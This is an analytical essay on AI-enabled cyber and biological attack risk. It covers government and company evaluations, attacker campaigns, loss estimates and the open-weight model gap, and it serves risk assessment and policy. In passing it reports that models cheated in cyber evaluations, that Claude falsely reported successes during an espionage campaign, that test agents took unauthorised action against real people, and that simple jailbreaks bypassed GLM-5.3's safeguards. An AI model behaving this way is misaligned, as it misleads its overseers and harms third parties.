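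Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed a range. AISI concluded that the progress was not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

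These networks were easy targets, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many recommended security practices and, unlike the earlier networks, has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 worth of computing. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and used $429 worth.

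AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what someone could do after getting round them, or with an equally capable model that had none. Zero Energy also has no security staff watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's view that the latest models could "possibly – perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards.

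AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A high score can therefore overstate a model's skill unless the testers check how the model succeeded.

The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested models on real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model completed any task in the hardest group. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a web browser and a mobile phone, which Irregular is reporting to the companies or projects responsible. In separate tests, it avoided detection 52 per cent of the time, about the same as its predecessor's 51 per cent. Detection matters because a defender who notices an intruder early can often limit the damage.

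OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI said its own results supported the rating for both Astra models. However, Irregular found no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. These findings are compatible if Zero Energy, though well defended by ordinary standards, is easier to attack than Irregular's hardest targets.

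AISI also measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase each year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

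In July AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would repeat Mythos's more recent jump in capability. The NCSC nonetheless expects open models to reach roughly the capability of the Astra models during 2027. After that, a government could no longer keep the capability from attackers by ordering a company to withdraw a product.

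### What attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The model sometimes reported successes it hadn't had. *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, published by Palo Alto Networks, describes the campaign as a complete change in how cyberwarfare works, but the company sells security products and the reported results were more modest than that description. The campaign showed that a capable group was willing to hand most of an operation to a model, a year before the systems that solved Zero Energy.

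Larger-scale attacks seem to have started in autumn 2026. On 3 November, British officials said that companies were discovering many more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements may be true, because the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses that their victims had never fixed.

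Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the NCSC, AI tools let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. The attacks were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. On this evidence, AI has so far mainly increased the number of attacks people can attempt.

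The attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, so Ball's argument about incentives applies less to these attacks. If a gang downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese company, an American developer's auditors can't stop it, and a victim in Manchester has little hope of collecting damages. Developers can do more about illegal resale, by checking more carefully who buys access and how they use it.

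Japan has published the clearest numbers. Its Personal Information Protection Commission received 166 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in April 2026, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times September's daily rate. There were 1,256 reports in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

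The increase is too large to dismiss, but a company and its contractor may both report the same breach, so one break-in at a widely used supplier could produce many reports. The commission's total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once. Its table doesn't record whether attackers used AI, so the figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, and the timing fits what the NCSC saw in Britain.

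On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been using AI against organisations around the world since at least October, including in government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. The bulletin calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order replaced the older term. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that America's cybersecurity agency had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. Neither agency gave a figure for losses. The FBI describes operations that end in the theft of data, which can be very harmful but is far less destructive than shutting down a power grid.

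November's technology outages do not belong in this record. Within a week, faults disrupted Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network failure led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Skinner notes one partial exception, a cybersecurity incident that the Department of Agriculture reported in its systems.

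Some AI-enabled attacks have had no human attacker. The break-in at Hugging Face was one example. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A record limited to attacks by criminals and spies would omit these cases, and a law limited to misuse would not cover them.

### How large the losses could be

Ball gave no model for his figure of $5 trillion, which is about 4 per cent of annual world output. The two best-known real events were hundreds of times smaller. Western governments blame Russia's military for the NotPetya attack, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5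 million computers with a faulty update, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that this cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

For larger losses the only evidence is imaginary scenarios. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published several with academic and industry partners.

| Event or scenario | Loss | What the figure covers or assumes |
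|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the largest American companies |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion | Damage worldwide |
| Lloyd's ransomware scenario, 2019 | $85 billion to $193 billion | Malicious software locks data at more than 600,000 businesses within a day |
| Lloyd's power grid scenario, 2015 | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power |
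| Lloyd's payments scenario, 2023 | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | An attack on a major payments system disrupts business worldwide, and the loss is five years of reduced output |
| Ball's cyberattack, 2026 | $5 trillion | No model |

Ball's figure is within the payments scenario's range but above its weighted average of $3.5 trillion. Lloyd's sells cyber insurance and benefits when customers take such scenarios seriously, but the results depend more on how long the disruption lasts than on its motives. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within hours, and nearly all the affected computers were working again within about a week. If banks could restore payments as quickly, the world would probably not lose trillions.

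The high figures also exceed what a court would order a developer to pay, because most of the $3.5 trillion is lost output and victims usually can't recover purely financial losses. A developer might survive an attack that cost the world several trillion dollars, because it wouldn't have to pay for most of the damage. Its incentive to prevent the attack would be just as weak as if it had gone bankrupt.

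Smaller disasters may deserve more attention than the attack Ball describes. Lloyd's considered its power grid scenario likely enough to fall within the one-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to survive. At those odds, even the lower loss estimate of $243 billion averages about $1.2 billion a year. Baker's odds of 1 in 10,000 give Ball's attack an expected cost of only $500 million. The Lloyd's estimate covers any attacker, with or without AI, so AI companies should not be assigned all of that $1.2 billion. A developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay for the damage from such a blackout, so its incentive to prevent one depends mainly on whether a court would hold it liable.

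The legal thresholds are lower still. California sets two, $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. NotPetya cost ten times the first, although lost sales might not count as property damage. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment, killed 42 to 67 American hospital patients covered by Medicare between 2016 and 2021. Those deaths were spread over many attacks and six years, but a campaign that shut down many hospitals in the same week could cause as many in a single incident.

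To do damage in the hundreds of billions, attackers would have to want to disable something that many organisations share, and be able to keep it disabled for weeks. Criminals usually want money, which they couldn't collect if the banking system collapsed. Governments have more destructive capability but fear retaliation. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them. None of the incidents caused a national catastrophe. AI could change this most by helping people who want destruction for its own sake but have so far lacked the skill. It could also make accidents more likely, such as the spread of NotPetya well beyond the country its makers were targeting.

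### When both sides have the same tools

The same AI model can help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses in a system. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, spot intruders and respond to them automatically. Defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, as was true with older flaw-finding tools, and a software company can fix a flaw for millions of customers with one update. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

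But a fix protects a hospital only after somebody has installed it. Suppose criminals need 30 days to learn how to use a newly discovered flaw and the hospital needs 20 days to install the update. The hospital is then protected ten days before the criminals can attack. If AI cuts the criminals' time to two days and the hospital's to 15, the hospital is exposed for 13 days, even though both sides have become faster. AI can speed up writing a fix much more easily than installing it, which may require doctors to stop using a scanner or a small water company to hire an engineer.

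The WannaCry attack of May 2017 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. It still disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and health trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The hospitals had nearly two months to install the fix before the attack, and AI could now reduce that time to days.

According to The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates that organisations must install on systems they have neglected for decades. Installing updates in a hurry can also cause outages, as the CrowdStrike update showed. The Associated Press reported that the American director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's November outage to work on fixing flaws. A hospital that installs every update immediately may cause the shutdown it is trying to prevent, but testing each update for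 a month may leave time for an attack.

The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. It's still unclear who will benefit in the long run. If companies can use AI to remove most flaws before they sell their software, attackers will have fewer to find. But old equipment will remain vulnerable for longer, and hospitals and utilities own a lot of it.

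A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, adds that when both sides have comparable tools, the advantage shifts to areas where human skill still matters, such as attacks on physical machinery or help from insiders. That would be reassuring about the risk of a blackout if models stayed weak at attacking industrial systems. The newer Mythos's success on Cooling Tower, a simulated plant, suggests they may not, although the simulation has no defenders and is much easier to attack than a real plant. NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement in November forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

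### Signs that losses are approaching a developer's limit

Even a large rise in ordinary breaches would not bring losses close to $400 billion. IBM put the global average cost of a data breach at about $4.4 million in 2025. At that average, the 2,094 Japanese reports from April to mid-October would come to roughly $9 billion, about the same as NotPetya. Losses of $400 billion would require around 90,000 breaches of average cost, or one event forty times as expensive as NotPetya. Thousands of separate breaches would also involve many attackers and several models, so a single developer would probably not owe the whole amount.

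Several developments would show that the danger was growing towards that level:

- One attack causes more than $100 billion of losses, ten times NotPetya, and investigators can show that the attackers depended on a particular developer's model.
- Attackers using AI disable several banks, hospitals or utilities at once, and recovery takes weeks.
- Models keep succeeding in tests where skilled defenders are watching and trying to remove them.
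- The time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks keeps falling, while hospitals and small utilities take as long as before to install fixes.

The losses from an attack are the most direct evidence, but they would come too late to prevent that attack. Tests with active defenders would give an earlier warning, and AISI said in April that it planned to run them. The spread of open models will also provide evidence. If people can download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027 and losses from individual attacks are still in the low billions two years later, Ball's figure will look much less plausible. If a single attack has cost $50 billion by then, a developer could still pay, but there would be much less reason to assume that it could pay for the next one.

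## How serious the risk of AI-assisted biological attack is

COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about nine times Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. A deliberate epidemic that bad would bankrupt any AI company that a court held responsible. This is one reason people often treat biology as the strongest case for Ball's exception. Payment also cannot bring back the dead, and because a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, one person could harm millions.

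The risk is hard to measure because no attack on this scale has ever happened. Contaminated letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, laboratories and trained scientists, tried for years to make biological weapons and isn't known to have killed anyone with them. Researchers therefore have to estimate the danger from tests of AI models, experiments with volunteers and expert judgment.

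### From information to harm

To cause an epidemic, an attacker would have to learn what to do, obtain the materials, carry out the laboratory work and release the pathogen. Failure at any stage would stop the attack. AI models mainly supply knowledge, though they can also help troubleshoot laboratory work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that dangerous abilities are therefore harder to define in biology than in cybersecurity. A model can find and exploit a software flaw itself, but a person still has to carry out the laboratory work.

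Each kind of study covers only part of this sequence. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025 by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures what models know. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examines how well novices did on written and computer tasks with a model's help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic.

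| Study | Subjects | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5, on 322 virology questions | Human experts, many answering only some of the questions | 52 per cent correct, more than any expert |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices with AI models, on written and computer tasks | Novices with only the internet | About 17 per cent correct, against 5 per cent |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A group of 8 to 10 people with Claude, planning for up to two days | A similar group with only the internet | Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift |
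| Hong and colleagues | 77 novices with AI models, in a laboratory for eight weeks | 76 novices with only the internet | 5.2 per cent finished the main tasks, against 6.6 per cent |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters | The same people's estimates without more capable AI | Experts' median rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year |

### What models know

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories and excludes openly hazardous material. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct answer, which helps explain why human experts average 22 per cent. Anthropic notes that those experts were answering questions in their own specialities, and that Claude went from below their level to well above it within a year.

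Scores have since levelled off. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, reports scores of 58 per cent for that model, 59 per cent for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 55 per cent for Opus 5. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer reveal much about what newer models can do. Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are more relevant to real danger.

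A high score is also only limited evidence that a model could enable a biological attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another AI model, describes the test as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

The study by Zhang and colleagues is somewhat closer to misuse because it tested people using models. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.4, and novices using AI still got more than four in five wrong. On one long-form virology task, AI brought no improvement, with novices who used it scoring 0.53 and the others 0.58.

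### Company trials and safeguards

Companies began to apply stronger biological safeguards in 2025, before they had clear evidence that their models were dangerous. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could seriously help an attacker. OpenAI put ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for trials with human participants at seven companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

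By 2026 such precautions had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, puts all three GPT-5.6 models in the High category, including the cheapest. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's newest model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while biomedical researchers can apply for access to Mythos. These decisions show that the companies take the danger seriously, but they aren't evidence that the danger is real if the companies made them because they were uncertain.

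Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the lower threshold, so it applies safeguards as though it does. It concluded that the model doesn't cross the higher one.

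That conclusion rests largely on the judgment of experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. The biologists gave the model a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. A group of Anthropic's science fellows also tried to plan an attack, but reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

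The experts considered some of the scenarios they developed with Mythos 5.1 largely feasible. The results may have depended on how much the user knew. The model tended to start with overconfident plans and present guesses as facts, then correct itself when challenged. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others left them in their plans.

The results for earlier and later models are similar. *CB Threat Models* summarizes a trial of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in which no participant produced a plan that graders found both highly dependent on the model's help and credibly executable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for the version released in November. Graders estimated that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report so far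 has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees that the November model doesn't cross the higher threshold. But he complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have crossed it, and he doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model in advance. Anthropic also designs the assessment, chooses the experts and decides what the results mean. An outside verifier of the kind Ball proposes could at least check whether the company had set its standard before seeing the scores.

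### The laboratory trial

Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that imitate parts of producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and were trained only in safety and in using AI. About half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with some safety filters switched off. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

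Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three main tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, chance could easily have hidden a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40 per cent of the group with AI and 19 per cent of the group without it to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

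The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they typically did so about six days sooner. AI users also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than one they had planned in advance.

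A trial like this is also expensive and slow. METR (2026) puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and says it took the full attention of four people for more than a year. By the time Active Site published the results in February 2026, the models it had tested were out of date.

### Why tests and trials can disagree

Experts write the questions in a test, so the model receives a clear problem in the right technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Among participants who could use AI, those who used it more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

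The models' own mistakes offer another explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. At first, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have got this step right, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

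According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent rather than 21 per cent. Many of the others had followed bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

This is good evidence that the 2025 result underestimates what newer models could do for novices, but it doesn't show by how much. The 29 people with a workable plan may have been more capable than the people whose plans were wrong, and 17 of them still failed. Better advice would remove one obstacle, but only another laboratory trial can show how many more people would then succeed.

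### People who already have training

Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, so they did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists. Trained biologists can recognise a bad answer and already have many of the practical skills. AI could still help them in an unfamiliar field, which is roughly what Anthropic's experts meant by a score of 2.

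SecureBio came to a similar view after three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5. The models usually refused to give practical details about dangerous work but would discuss it in general terms. SecureBio thought this would probably make them less useful to novices, but that an experienced person might still benefit from the general direction.

Trained scientists also appear in the limited evidence from real use. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have had dangerous applications. Anthropic, which disclosed the cases in September, blocked the conversations. Legitimate research can look dangerous, so these cases don't establish that anyone was planning an attack, but they suggest that a policy aimed only at novices would miss some of the people worth watching.

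There are far fewer trained biologists than potential novices, and most people with the skill to cause harm have no wish to. Whether a small uplift for many novices matters more than a large uplift for a few experts depends on how many people in each group would try to cause harm, which none of these studies measures.

### The dispute over practical skill

Sceptics think that laboratory skill and materials remain the real obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker needs both, and Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests that money and scientific training may not be enough. In Active Site's trial, about 94 per cent of participants couldn't finish the main tasks, even with up to 156 hours in a laboratory already built and stocked for them. The tasks were separate and in some cases simplified, so a real attempt would be harder.

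In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that sceptics treat very different abilities as one when they refer to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. They argue that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques within days or weeks, while diagnosing a completely new problem may take years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory skills are common. They claim that the simplest kind of biological misuse requires no more than these skills.

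The trial supports part of this reply. Many people thought a beginner could learn the careful handling needed to grow cells only from a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But the low completion rate for the whole sequence suggests that learning one skill is much easier than combining several. Jia and colleagues' claim about the simplest kind of misuse is also hard for outsiders to check, because nobody should publish the details that would prove it.

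The need for practical skill therefore looks like a real obstacle but not a permanent one, and AI may weaken it by reducing failed attempts. Getting materials is a separate obstacle, which Active Site's trial didn't test because it supplied them. Even a skilled attacker with a perfect plan might fail to get them, for instance if a supplier screened orders for synthetic DNA.

### What forecasters expect

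*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it came before AI models could answer virology questions better than virologists.

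In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and a group of generalist forecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent under several assumptions about AI, including that a model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Of the experts, 59 per cent had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

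GPT-5.5 outscored every individual expert on SecureBio's test in April 2026, so models have probably come close to that condition or already met it. That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5 per cent, because the experts who gave that figure were judging how much a high test score would matter in practice before anyone had seen the result of the laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed by the institute expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the trial, compared with 12 per cent of the others. They greatly overestimated how much AI would help. They may have made the same mistake about epidemics, although their forecasts could prove more accurate with newer models.

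### An expected-loss example

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, tries to estimate harm from test results. It supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of people with science degrees to produce a dangerous pathogen and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. GovAI estimates that this would cause an average of 12,000 additional deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion.

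Those figures imply two assumptions that make it possible to redo the calculation with other probabilities:

- The epidemic would kill 1.4 million people on average.
- Each life is worth about $8.3 million, within the range that American government agencies use.

An epidemic would then cost about $11.6 trillion, not counting closed businesses or people who fell ill and recovered. Multiplying this by the increase in probability gives the expected loss.

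| Increase in the yearly chance because of AI | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 14 | $116 million |
| 0.01 percentage points | 140 | $1.2 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,400 | $12 billion |
| 0.85 percentage points (GovAI's estimate) | 11,900 | $99 billion |

The probability is the least certain number in the calculation, and the expected loss is proportional to it. A safeguard that removed half the added risk and cost $500 million a year would be worthwhile if AI raised the probability by 0.01 percentage points, because it would avert about $580 million of expected loss, but not if AI raised it by only 0.001 points. A delay in releasing new models that removed half the added risk and cost users $20 billion a year would be worthwhile only if AI raised the probability by at least 0.35 points.

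If Anthropic could lose $875 billion, as assumed earlier, it could pay for about 105,000 deaths at the same value per life before becoming judgment-proof. That is close to the size of the epidemic the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, and less than a tenth of the average epidemic in GovAI's estimate. American courts don't award a standard sum for each death, so the real limit could be quite different.

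Tracing a smaller epidemic to a particular AI model may be even harder than tracing a cyberattack to one, because investigators would first have to establish that somebody had caused the outbreak. Scientists and governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began.

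## Whether to restrict AI models or strengthen defences

A government worried about an AI-assisted epidemic can require AI companies to add safeguards, limit who may use a model or hold back its release. It can also strengthen defences by making DNA suppliers check their orders, watching for outbreaks and storing masks. The nearest equivalent defence against cyberattacks is repairing the software that hospitals and water companies run. Both approaches require the state to spend money or give orders, and the dispute is over which prevents more harm for the cost.

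Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compare restricting AI models and strengthening defences to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for a warmer world. They argue that controls on developers become less practical as training gets cheaper. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. A rule for every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore cover more and more small developers. Limiting the rule to the leading few would keep it manageable, but it would miss companies that had caught up with last year's leaders.

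### How far behind open-weight models are

Holding back a model does little good once anyone can download an equally capable one. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the gap between open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed one Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Two newer estimates for cyber tasks come from Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, and from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December.

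| Estimate | Tasks | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

The last figure is the time between Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July. If it stays at four to seven months, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by the spring or early summer of 2027.

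The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because public questions end up in training data. Averages can also hide weaknesses in the hardest skills. In a joint test in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, 41 known software flaws to exploit. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so 20 times on average. But Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos became the first model to complete it.

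The estimates for biology are much vaguer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports SaferAI's judgment that open models are a few months behind on cyber and biological tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

### What a delay of a few months buys

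Staged access means giving a new model to vetted defenders first and to the public later, if at all. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's staged release of Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders' head start ended about five months after Mythos was announced, when GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison, but CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

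Most of the value of delaying attackers' access to a new model comes from the repairs defenders make in the meantime. Suppose attackers with the model would do $12 billion of damage a year, and staged access keeps it from them for five months. If defenders do nothing with the time, the delay avoids $5 billion of damage once. If they repair enough software to halve the damage, they avoid the same $5 billion and another $6 billion in every later year. Halving the damage is an optimistic assumption, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw and companies keep writing new software with new flaws.

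But software makers often publish a fix before it reaches users. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could take advantage of that delay. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks from fixes for six Firefox releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start that produces thousands of fixes could therefore help attackers if the fixes reach users slowly.

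Early access to a model also does little for a small hospital that has no staff to run the model. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios added that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

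A head start of a few months helps less in biology. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from a published genome to authorisation, even with enormous public funding and a known virus. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports that OpenAI has begun giving a life-sciences model to vetted biodefence partners. That may speed up research, but five months is not enough time to build a stockpile of masks or a national disease-surveillance network unless the government has already started.

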